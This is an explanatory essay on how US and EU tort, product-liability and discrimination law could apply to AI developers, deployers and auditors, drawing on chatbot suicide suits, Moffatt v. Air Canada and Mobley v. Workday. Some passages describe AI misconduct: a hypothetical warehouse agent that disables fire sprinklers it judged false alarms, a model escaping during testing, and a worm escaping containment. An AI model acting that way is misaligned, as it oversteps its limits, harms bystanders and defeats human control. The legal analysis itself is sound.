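In a negligence case, a jury can judge a company's conduct against safeguards that other companies adopted voluntarily, but only after someone has suffered harm. If most developers followed Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access, for example, a jury could come to see outside evaluation as normal practice and hold its absence against a developer that refused it.

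In the earlier example, a hospital patient was injured by a medical chatbot whose developer had skipped its safety tests. In a negligence claim, the patient has to prove a duty of care, a breach of that duty, causation and a kind of harm that the law compensates.

### Duty

The patient should have little trouble establishing a duty of care. A company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk of physical injury or property damage, according to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024).

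Duty is harder to establish when another person inflicted the harm. A woman has sued OpenAI over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI says it couldn't have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. US law generally doesn't require people to protect strangers from third parties. The California Supreme Court recognized an exception in *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), holding that a psychotherapist whose patient threatened to kill a particular woman had to take reasonable steps to protect her. A chatbot developer isn't obviously in a therapist's position, but the plaintiff can also argue that OpenAI's own product increased the danger, an argument that doesn't depend on the exception.

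Safety frameworks can weaken a developer's defence when courts ask whether the harm was foreseeable. A developer that publishes a plan to stop criminals from using its models in cyberattacks will find it hard to claim that such an attack was unforeseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect many courts to accept this reasoning but expect states to differ, as states have over gun makers' liability for shootings.

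### Four ways a standard can show a breach

"Reasonable care" gives a jury very little to go on, so both sides look for something more specific to compare the developer's conduct with.

#### What the rest of the industry does

In March 1928, two coal barges sank in a storm off New Jersey. Their tugs had no working radio receivers, so the crews missed forecasts that would have sent them to shelter. Most tug companies didn't supply receivers either, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the federal appeals judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner responsible because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device.

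Custom therefore counts more heavily against a company than for it. If a developer omits a safeguard that all its rivals use, the patient has strong evidence of negligence. Following industry practice helps a developer's defence, but a jury can still decide that the whole industry was careless. OpenAI's reply to California, that other labs face the same challenge, might help the company in a negligence case but wouldn't be a complete defence.

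*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) relies on the tugboat case to argue that voluntary standards, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, already have legal force. The paper is right that a jury may consider such a standard even though no law requires developers to follow it. But NIST's framework doesn't specify which tests to run, so a developer could follow it and still skip the one that would have protected the patient. A standard that prescribed 3,000 medical questions and a pass mark would be far more useful to a jury.

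It can also be hard to prove that a custom exists. Most Seoul signatories have published safety frameworks, which is some evidence that having a framework is customary, but not that any particular safeguard in them is.

#### The company's own rules

A company's safety rules can be evidence of what reasonable care requires. The California Supreme Court accepted this in *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), a case about a fatal collision with a police car answering an emergency call. An organisation that writes a safety rule has usually judged that the precaution is practical. If an AI developer skipped tests that its own safety framework called for, it would struggle to argue that they were impossible or pointless.

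A company's internal rules don't set the legal standard, however. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer slipped on a puddle in a store's garden section, and the judge told the jury that it could treat Wal-Mart's manual as evidence of ordinary care. Indiana's Supreme Court ordered a new trial because that instruction invited jurors to apply Wal-Mart's view of proper care instead of the legal standard. A company may ask more of its staff than the law requires, and turning every internal rule into a legal duty would make companies with stricter rules easier to sue.

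#### Protection that other people rely on

Someone who takes on a task to protect others may have to do it carefully, even if they had no duty to take it on. In *Indian Towing v. United States* (1955), a tug ran aground after a lighthouse went dark. The US Supreme Court held that the Coast Guard didn't have to provide the light, but that once it did and sailors relied on the light, the Coast Guard had to take reasonable care to keep it working.

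In many US courts, a person who carelessly performs a protective service can be liable to an injured third party if the carelessness increased the danger, if somebody else owed the third party that service, or if somebody relied on the service. Suppose a chatbot developer tells a hospital that it will check the chatbot's answers around the clock. The hospital reassigns the nurses who had been checking them, and the developer then lets its monitoring lapse. An injured patient would have a good claim against the developer, even if the patient had never heard of the assurance, because the hospital relied on it.

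A published safety framework is much weaker support for such a claim. Few people remove their own safeguards because they read one, and courts have disagreed about whether a promise is enough when the company never began the task. Safety research also doesn't amount to a promise to protect everyone who might benefit from it. In *Artiglio v. Corning* (1998), women with silicone breast implants sued Dow Chemical, which had studied silicone's toxicity for the company that made the implants. The California Supreme Court held that this research did not give Dow Chemical a duty to protect them.

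#### A standard that a statute adopts

Legislatures can turn a private standard into law, as many have done with the National Fire Protection Association's electrical code. In California, breaking a safety law creates a presumption of negligence if the law aimed to prevent the kind of accident that occurred and protect the kind of person who was harmed. A company can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a reasonable person trying to obey the law would have done.

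Whether breaking a law supports a claim for damages can depend on the law's purpose. In the English case *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), a shipowner had carried sheep without the pens that the law required, and a storm washed them overboard. The sheep's owner lost his claim because the rule was meant to stop the spread of disease.

A developer that breaches its SB 53 duty to follow its own framework might face the presumption of negligence. A person injured in a mass cyberattack would have a reasonable argument for it if the developer had skipped a safeguard that its framework required. The hospital patient's claim would probably fail, as the sheep owner's did, because SB 53 is aimed at catastrophes and the patient suffered a different kind of harm. Obeying a statute or meeting a standard is normally only evidence of reasonable care, unless the legislature has created a safe harbour.

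### Working out what care was worth

Learned Hand gave negligence a simple formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), after a barge broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard. If B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of an accident without it and L the size of the loss, it is negligent to omit the precaution when

B < P × L.

Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million and would prevent an accident that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $5 billion loss. The expected loss is $5 million, so a developer that omits the safeguard is negligent. The answer depends heavily on the probability:

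| Chance of the accident | Expected loss | Is it negligent to omit the $2 million safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $50 million | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | $5 million | Yes |
| 1 in 2,500 | $2 million | Break-even |
| 1 in 10,000 | $500,000 | No |
| 1 in 100,000 | $50,000 | No |

These figures assume that the safeguard always works. If it prevented only a third of such accidents, it would save about $1.7 million on average when the chance was 1 in 1,000, less than it costs. The cost must also include any delay. If holding back a model cost $500 million, the formula would require it only when the chance of the $5 billion accident exceeded 1 in 10.

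Nobody has good statistics on rare AI accidents, so experts could reasonably disagree widely about which row of the table applies. Suppose the developer thinks the probability of an accident is 90% likely to be 1 in 100,000 and 10% likely to be 1 in 100. Its average estimate is slightly above 1 in 1,000, which makes the expected loss about $5 million. The developer should buy the safeguard even though it thinks the danger is probably trivial.

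A trial might not reach that answer. The plaintiff must show that negligence is more likely than not, and a juror might stop after deciding that the low estimate is probably correct. It would be better to ask what a careful developer, facing the same uncertainty, would have done before the accident. Hindsight may instead push jurors toward finding negligence, since a 1 in 1,000 chance can look like an obvious danger after an accident. In practice, courts usually ask jurors what a reasonably careful person would have done, and jurors don't calculate anything.

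A private standard can spare jurors much of this argument. If an expert body has already recommended the $2 million safeguard, jurors don't have to estimate the probability of harm themselves and can ask whether the developer installed it. But if developers dominated the body that wrote the standard, it may just reflect their optimism about the risk.

### Causation and the kinds of harm that count

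The patient must also show that the developer's carelessness caused the injury. If the developer skipped a test, the patient has to prove that the test would have revealed the fault and that the developer would then have fixed it. Most US courts require proof that this is more likely than not. If the test had a 40% chance of preventing the injury, the patient would usually recover nothing, but at 60% they could recover full damages.

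Some victims won't know whom to blame. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a person whose bank login is stolen may never discover that the thief used AI, let alone which model. AI agents make it even harder to connect an injury to a particular human decision. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates other agents that copy protected material on a large scale. Nobody can sue the agents, and the user and developer can both say they never told the agents to copy it. Mukherjee and Chang want courts to judge how careful the people behind a system were by examining its goals, its ability to predict consequences and its safeguards. This would make a developer's choice of safeguards central to the case, although the court would still need a standard to compare those safeguards with.

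Negligence law mainly compensates physical injury and damage to property. It usually doesn't cover purely economic loss, meaning money that someone loses without suffering either. A gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015 drove thousands of residents from their homes, and local businesses lost customers. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court held that the businesses could not recover those losses in negligence. An AI-driven attack that shut down a payment network for a week might likewise cost shops billions of dollars that they could not recover from a negligent developer.

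### Is a model a product?

The patient could also bring a product liability claim, which doesn't always require proof of carelessness. But product liability law developed around physical goods. The American Law Institute's influential summary of the law, which Mukherjee and Chang cite, defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially, but also includes some things that are similar enough to such property.

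In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on an encyclopedia and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product. It distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools, and suggested that software might be more like a chart. Courts could treat chatbots either way, since they are software that people use as a tool but most of what they produce is words.

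In May 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues wrote that courts most often declined to treat software as a product unless it was part of a physical object. A year later, a federal judge ruled that a chatbot app could be a product. Courts have also allowed product liability claims over the design of social media platforms. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes a shift towards judging software by how it functions rather than whether it is tangible.

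#### Defective design and missing warnings

California has two tests for a defective design. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and the second if the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. The second test resembles the Hand formula, except that under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the injured person shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. If nobody can establish the probability of an accident, the uncertainty counts against the developer rather than the injured person.

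Industry practice is relevant in strict product liability, but it matters less than in negligence because a product can be defective even if its maker behaved reasonably. In *Kim v. Toyota* (2018), a driver lost control of a pickup truck that lacked electronic stability control. Toyota showed the jury that its competitors didn't fit the system as standard on similar trucks either. The California Supreme Court held that such evidence can help a jury weigh a design's risks and benefits, but that following custom doesn't prove a design is safe.

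A product can also be defective because it lacks a warning about a danger its maker knew or could have known about. A developer's safety report helps prove what the developer knew, but it is a poor substitute for a warning to users, because few patients or parents will read a long technical document before using a chatbot.

### What the chatbot suits have decided

Sewell Setzer, a Florida teenager, began using Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to fictional characters, shortly after he turned 14. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer and Google, which had close ties to the developer. She alleged, among other things, that Google had refused to release an earlier chatbot by the app's engineers because it didn't meet Google's own safety and fairness standards.

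In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* to proceed. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that she found Garcia had properly alleged a duty of care. She also held that the app was a product for claims arising from its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She wasn't yet prepared to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

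Conway's distinction between the app and its ideas may be hard to apply. A missing age check is clearly part of the app, and a character's opinion about death looks like the expression of an idea. But a developer trains a model to produce some kinds of answer and avoid others, so the model's tendency to encourage a suicidal user could be either. At that stage of the case, Conway also had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, warned that such early wins may give plaintiffs "false hope". The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or its developer negligent.

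#### OpenAI's rules as evidence

The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025) relies much more directly on a developer's published policies. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents allege negligence, defective design and failure to warn. OpenAI denies responsibility.

The Raines allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o into one week to launch the model a day before a Google event. They cite the Preparedness Framework, which they describe as requiring extensive evaluation by experts and third-party auditors for high-risk systems. The framework doesn't suit their claim well, because it deals with catastrophic risks rather than suicide, and OpenAI had rated GPT-4o as medium risk overall.

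The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, relates much more closely to what happened. According to the Raines, it required ChatGPT to refuse requests for help with self-harm, but also to "assume best intentions" and not to ask users what they meant. They also allege that its rules were stricter for requests for copyrighted material than for requests about suicide. OpenAI's systems allegedly flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm but never ended a conversation, although ChatGPT routinely refused to reproduce copyrighted books. If the Raines can prove this, it will be strong evidence that OpenAI already had a workable safeguard and could have extended it to conversations about self-harm at little cost.

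In October 2025 the family amended the complaint to focus on changes to these rules, citing revisions in May 2024 and February 2025, according to Futurism. The February revision allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from a list in OpenAI's Model Spec two months before Adam died, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025). TIME (2025) reported that the Raines' lawyers say this shows intentional misconduct and not just reckless indifference, which could increase the damages. They would have to prove that OpenAI knew about the danger and disregarded it. OpenAI could reply that abruptly refusing to talk to a suicidal person can also be harmful, so it might have had good reasons for the change.

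OpenAI's main defence is causation. In its answer, it argued that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown risk factors for several years before he used it (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). It also argued that Adam misused ChatGPT, since its terms require minors to have a parent's permission and prohibit users from bypassing its safeguards. The terms may reduce OpenAI's liability, but they don't settle the case, because a company generally has to design its product for misuse it can foresee, and OpenAI could foresee that teenagers would ignore the terms.

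#### The later cases

Many similar claims have followed. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI so that one judge in San Francisco can handle the questions they share, according to the National Law Review. In October Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more cases that it expected to join them. One concerns Mathias Habib, who died at 15, and the other two concern adults who allegedly developed psychosis.

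The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, is suing OpenAI in federal court. A separate state case concerns his mother's death. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause the estate's case because he doubted that the state case would resolve every issue (Daily Journal, 2026). The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective.

In a suit over a man's suicide after he used Google's Gemini chatbot, Google argues that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" aren't suitable for product liability (Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The argument has some force when a user steers a conversation somewhere no designer could predict, but it is weaker when the same kind of dangerous answer appears in many conversations, since that suggests a design problem.

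A case from October 2026 shows how a developer's rules can help both sides. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for her to reduce the medication that was keeping her alive. OpenAI can argue that she broke its policy on medical advice, while her parents can cite the same policy to argue that OpenAI knew such advice was dangerous and supplied it anyway.

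### The EU's new product rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which replaces rules from 1985, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. US courts are still debating whether software counts as one. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and a substantial later change to an older product may bring it under the new rules. Free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

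An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. The directive also makes proof easier. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions.

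Breaking a private standard or voluntary framework doesn't create a presumption of defect, because neither is mandatory. But when a court decides how much safety people were entitled to expect, it must consider how the company presented its product. A court could therefore judge a chatbot more strictly if its developer advertised rigorous medical testing.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, but not purely economic loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a business selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it merely loses their money. ActuIA notes that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear losses caused by its agent.

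Product liability claims over a chatbot's bad advice could be difficult to win. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product because it printed wrong advice. The Austrian paper's column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The preamble to the EU's revised Product Liability Directive likewise excludes information from what counts as a product. A developer may argue that its chatbot only supplied information, and a patient harmed by the advice would reply that a defect in the software produced it.

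Accidents before release are a larger gap, because a company isn't liable under the directive for a product it never placed on the market. If a model escaped during testing, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, European victims would have to rely on national negligence law. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made causation easier to prove in such cases, but withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Parliament's centrist parties disagree about reviving the rules. One Green member argued against excusing harmful AI as innovation, since nobody would excuse an exploding phone charger that way.

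### Can the threat of lawsuits make developers careful?

Van der Merwe and colleagues think tort law has an important but secondary role. Courts can respond to a new danger without waiting for an agency to update its rules, and companies can't capture dozens of state court systems as easily as one regulator. Developers also have a reason to do more than regulations require, because compliance doesn't guarantee that they will win in court. In one of their 2024 examples, a company asks a model to create a computer worm, which escapes from the test environment and damages millions of machines. The company could be liable for inadequate containment. The worm was hypothetical, but a loss of control during testing has since occurred. California's suit over the Hugging Face attack relies on deception and public nuisance, but a company that suffered property damage in a similar attack might sue for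 negligence.

In the 2024 paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes strict liability for harm from the dangerous capabilities of advanced AI, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. Courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. But van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges are reluctant to add new activities to this category and usually stop applying strict liability once the maker has sold the dangerous object. Weil's proposal may therefore need legislation.

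#### Losses too large to pay

A company can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of damages deters it less as the possible harm further exceeds its assets. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million, but a developer with $50 billion in assets can lose only that amount, so its expected cost is $5 million. It would save money by not buying a $20 million safeguard that removed the risk, even if it were certain to lose every lawsuit.

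Weil proposes charging the developer earlier, through punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals the risk of a catastrophe. In the example, the developer escapes $95 million of expected cost. If the same risk has a 1 in 20 chance of causing a minor accident first, punitive damages of $1.9 billion after that accident would recover the $95 million in expectation. Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance.

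Existing law would make such an award very difficult to obtain. California allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages of ten or more times the actual harm will rarely be constitutional. If the minor accident did $10 million of damage, Weil's award would be 190 times as large. A jury would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that hadn't happened, with the same lack of data that makes the Hand formula hard to apply.

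Tort law also misses much of the harm that AI could do. Victims of hidden attacks may never find the cause, and businesses can't usually recover purely economic losses. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that election interference and damage to public debate are hard to treat as injuries to particular people. Most claims settle, and those that don't can take years, so courts may provide little guidance while the technology changes. Liability may favour reckless companies, because a developer that underestimates its risks will be less worried about being sued and will release its models sooner. Strict liability could instead discourage useful models, since developers would pay for all the harm but receive only part of the benefit. Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that society should probably prefer regulation to liability if forced to choose.

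#### When safety documents help the other side

Negligence law can also discourage companies from investigating risks, because a developer that documents a danger and then releases the model has created evidence for future plaintiffs. In *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a burning Pinto, partly because Ford's own tests and cost estimates showed that it knew of the fuel tank's weaknesses and could have fixed them cheaply. The Raines rely on similar material that OpenAI published voluntarily in its safety report for a later model, GPT-5. In that report, GPT-4o got a perfect score on one self-harm test when it received a single question but only 73.5% in longer conversations.

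Kierans and colleagues think that careful documentation will usually reduce a responsible company's liability. They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers agreed that good governance records can protect an operator. That evidence is useful, but US nuclear operators work under detailed regulation and a statutory cap on liability. AI developers have neither, so they have more to fear from a damaging document and less guidance about which records would protect them.

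A developer can also be negligent for failing to discover a danger that an ordinary test would have revealed, and having no records may look worse to a jury than an honest account of a difficult decision. In California, plaintiffs generally can't use improvements a company makes after an accident, such as parental controls if OpenAI added them, to prove that it was negligent before. But the California Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that this protection doesn't apply to strict product liability.

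Legislatures can reduce developers' incentive to stay ignorant of risks by making risk assessments compulsory, as SB 53 partly does. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures could also treat a documented investigation as evidence of reasonable care, or replace negligence with strict liability for some risks. Under strict liability, a developer would owe compensation whether or not it had documented the risk, although its documents could still expose it to punitive damages.

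## Who is responsible when a developer, a deployer and a certifier all played a part?

Suppose a warehouse company, the deployer, uses an AI agent to run its buildings overnight. The agent is built on a developer's model, and an auditor has certified the agent as safe to work unsupervised. One night the agent concludes that a series of fire alarms is false and shuts off the sprinklers to protect the stock from water. The fire spreads and destroys $100 million of the neighbours' property.

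The neighbours sue, and a jury finds all three companies negligent. It assigns 50% of the fault to the deployer, which let the agent control the sprinklers with nobody on duty. It assigns 30% to the developer, whose tests had shown that the model sometimes disabled alarms that interrupted its work. The auditor gets the remaining 20% because it never tested the agent in an emergency.

### Dividing $100 million

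Under several liability, each company owes the neighbours only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the neighbours can collect the whole $100 million from any of the three companies, and a company that pays more than its share can recover the excess from the others through a claim for contribution. If all three can pay, each ends up paying only its own share under either rule.

The companies can change that split by contract. Suppose the deployer had agreed to indemnify the developer against outsiders' claims, and the auditor's contract capped its liability to the deployer at $2 million. If the neighbours collect everything from the deployer, it can't recover the developer's $30 million share, because the indemnity would require it to pay the money back. It can recover only $2 million of the auditor's $20 million share, so it bears $98 million itself.

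If the deployer is bankrupt and uninsured, the neighbours lose its $50 million share under several liability. Under joint and several liability, the developer and the auditor have to cover that share, which courts commonly divide between them in proportion to their fault. The developer then pays $60 million in total and the auditor $40 million.

| Who bears the loss, in $ millions | Deployer | Developer | Auditor | Neighbours |
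|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Deployer can pay** | | | | |
| Several liability | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| Joint and several liability | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| Joint and several, with indemnity and cap | 98 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Deployer can't pay** | | | | |
| Several liability | 0 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Joint and several liability | 0 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Joint and several, with indemnity and cap | 0 | 60 | 40 | 0 |

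The contract terms make no difference once the deployer is bankrupt. Its indemnity is worthless, and the cap limits only what the auditor owes the deployer. The neighbours never agreed to either term, so neither reduces their claim. Even if the deployer were solvent, the auditor would bear $20 million instead of $2 million if the neighbours chose to collect from it. Real indemnities, such as the one in Anthropic's standard terms, can also be narrower than this one.

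US states differ on which rule applies. California uses joint and several liability for economic losses, including damage to property, but only several liability for losses such as pain and suffering. If the fire had injured people, causing $60 million in medical costs and lost earnings and $40 million in pain and suffering, the deployer's bankruptcy would cost the victims half of the $40 million. The EU's Product Liability Directive makes companies that are liable for the same damage jointly and severally liable, and stops them from limiting a victim's claim by contract.

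### What decides the shares

Juries consider how careless each company was and how much its carelessness contributed to the harm. A company's control over the danger usually matters a lot. The deployer knew what it had connected the agent to and could have blocked its access to the sprinklers. Only the developer could correct the model's tendency to disable alarms.

Legal economists would put the liability on whoever could have prevented the accident most cheaply. If the developer could fix the model's habit for $5 million, while 1,000 deployers would each have to spend $50,000 on extra monitoring, the developer should fix it, because the monitoring would cost $50 million in total. But if only one deployer had connected the model to a sprinkler system, that deployer should have spent the $50,000. Jurors don't make this calculation explicitly, but both sides' lawyers will argue about who could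 easily have prevented the fire.

The developer will probably also argue that the deployer's decision to leave the agent unsupervised was an intervening act that broke the link between the model and the fire. This defence usually fails if the act was foreseeable. In *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting* (1980), a driver who had not taken his epilepsy medicine had a seizure, crashed into a roadworks site and hit a worker, who was badly burned. New York's highest court held that the contractor could still be liable for failing to adequately fence the site, because a car entering the site was the danger that a barrier should prevent. A developer that sells agents for overnight work can likewise expect customers to leave them alone overnight. It would have a much better defence if the deployer had removed a lock that kept the agent away from safety equipment.

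Foreseeable misuse works similarly. A ban on connecting the agent to fire systems would help the developer, but less so if the developer knew that customers routinely ignored it.

#### Suppliers of components

A developer can also argue that it supplied only a component. In US product liability law, the maker of a sound component is generally not liable just because another company built a dangerous product with it. In *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012), the California Supreme Court held that the makers of pumps and valves for warships weren't liable for asbestos in parts made by others.

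This defence has two limits. The component maker is liable if the component itself was defective, and the neighbours would argue that a tendency to disable alarms is a defect in the model. The component maker can also be liable if it took a substantial part in designing the combined product. A developer whose engineers helped the warehouse company connect the agent to the sprinklers would therefore be in a weaker position than one that only sold access to the model.

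Suppliers can sometimes rely on a knowledgeable buyer to deal with a danger they have warned it about, but the California Supreme Court held in *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016) that this reliance must be reasonable. A one-sentence warning about alarms deep in a model's safety report might be enough for a robotics company, but a warehouse company with no AI specialists may never read it.

### A deployer and its chatbot

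Deployers have had little success blaming their software. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Air Canada's chatbot said that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the airline issued their ticket. The chatbot linked to a page with the correct rule, that Air Canada didn't give the discount after the trip. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

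Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada defended itself badly. It gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and it relied on contract terms without producing them. A company with evidence of careful testing or a prominent disclaimer might do better. But Moffatt didn't have to find out who had built the chatbot or what had gone wrong inside it. If an outside company supplied it, Air Canada could try to recover the damages from that company under their contract.

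Moffatt won a claim for negligent misrepresentation, which compensates people who reasonably rely on a careless statement. This is an exception, because negligence law doesn't usually cover purely economic loss. It helps customers who receive bad information from a chatbot, but not the warehouse's neighbours, because they didn't rely on any statement.

### A vendor as its customers' agent

In *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in February 2023, a job applicant sued Workday, which supplied the screening software, but not the employers that used it. Cheng-chi Chang (2026) recounts in *Algorithm as Agent* that Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants through Workday's platform. All of them rejected him, often within minutes.

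The federal statutes Mobley relied on prohibit discrimination by employers, and define an employer to include "any agent" of one. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let him proceed on the theory that Workday was its customers' agent, because she found it plausible that they had delegated to it the job of rejecting and advancing applicants. She rejected a separate argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates (Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026). She wrote that treating software differently from human decision-makers could "gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era" (Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*). But a company that only sold a spreadsheet would not become an agent because an employer used it to filter out applicants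 over 40.

An agent normally acts under someone else's control. Chang argues that employers have enough control over Workday, even though they can't see how its software ranks people, because they can reconfigure the software, override its results or end the contract. The hardest cases involve software that only makes recommendations. Chang would treat the vendor as an agent if recruiters almost always follow its rankings, but not if they treat the rankings as one consideration among several. A developer that only publishes a model's weights would not be an agent, because the employer has delegated nothing to it.

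Lin's ruling does not make every AI vendor an agent of its customers. Agency was crucial because these statutes reach only employers, their agents and a few other bodies, whereas under negligence law a vendor owes its own duty of care. The ruling also does not release the employers. Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire* warns of joint liability, disputes over indemnities and later claims against employers that use such tools.

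Some states have adopted similar rules. California regulations that took effect in October 2025 define an "agent" to include anyone who performs a traditional function of an employer on the employer's behalf, even through an automated system. Connecticut has barred employers since 1 October 2026 from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

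#### Where the case stands

In May 2025 Lin provisionally let other applicants join the age-discrimination claim. On 22 June 2026 she mostly refused to dismiss newer claims, as Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports. She held that California's discrimination law can cover what Workday did at its California headquarters even if the applicants and jobs were elsewhere. She also let a claim proceed that the software rejects people because of signs of disability, such as gaps in employment history. Workday denies the allegations and says its tools look only at qualifications and don't make hiring decisions.

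More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim against Workday. On 10 November, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up that group and to reject wider classes that it says could include millions of applicants (Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026)). Workday argues that no evidence shows its AI features assessed most of the people who joined. It adds that applicants reported the same outcomes from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't. This comparison doesn't show whether the software changed who was rejected, because the outcomes were rejection or silence, which most job applications receive anyway.

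Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone, or whether Workday was in fact an agent.

### Changing a system under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role. The provider of a system, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the market, has far more duties than the deployer. If the system is "high-risk", as software that ranks job applicants usually is, the provider must manage its risks, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying these duties, which were due to start in August 2026.

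Under Article 25, another company takes over the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk
- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

An employer that set up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants could therefore become a provider. The original provider would no longer be responsible for that version under these rules, but it would have to give the employer the necessary information and technical access. It can avoid this duty by clearly stating in advance that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Even a restriction that is hard to enforce as a contract term can therefore affect each company's duties under the Act. When a company only rebrands a system, it and the original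 provider can agree to divide the duties differently.

The Act treats the underlying model separately. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that means more than 10^25 operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning requires. When a company adapts a model, the developer's duties for it will therefore usually stay with the developer.

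These rules establish whom a regulator should investigate, but not how a court should divide a $100 million loss. A company that failed to carry out a provider's duties would still be in a poor position when the court divided the loss.

### When nobody chose the act

The agent shut off the sprinklers even though nobody at the warehouse company told it to and nobody at the developer intended it to. Mukherjee and Chang call this problem a responsibility gap.

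The AI agent itself can't be held liable, because the law treats it as property and it has no money to pay damages. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that expressly deny AI legal personhood. Officials therefore pursue companies, as California did when it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. A California statute that took effect in January 2026 also bars companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from using the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was more at fault, so the statute doesn't settle who should pay.

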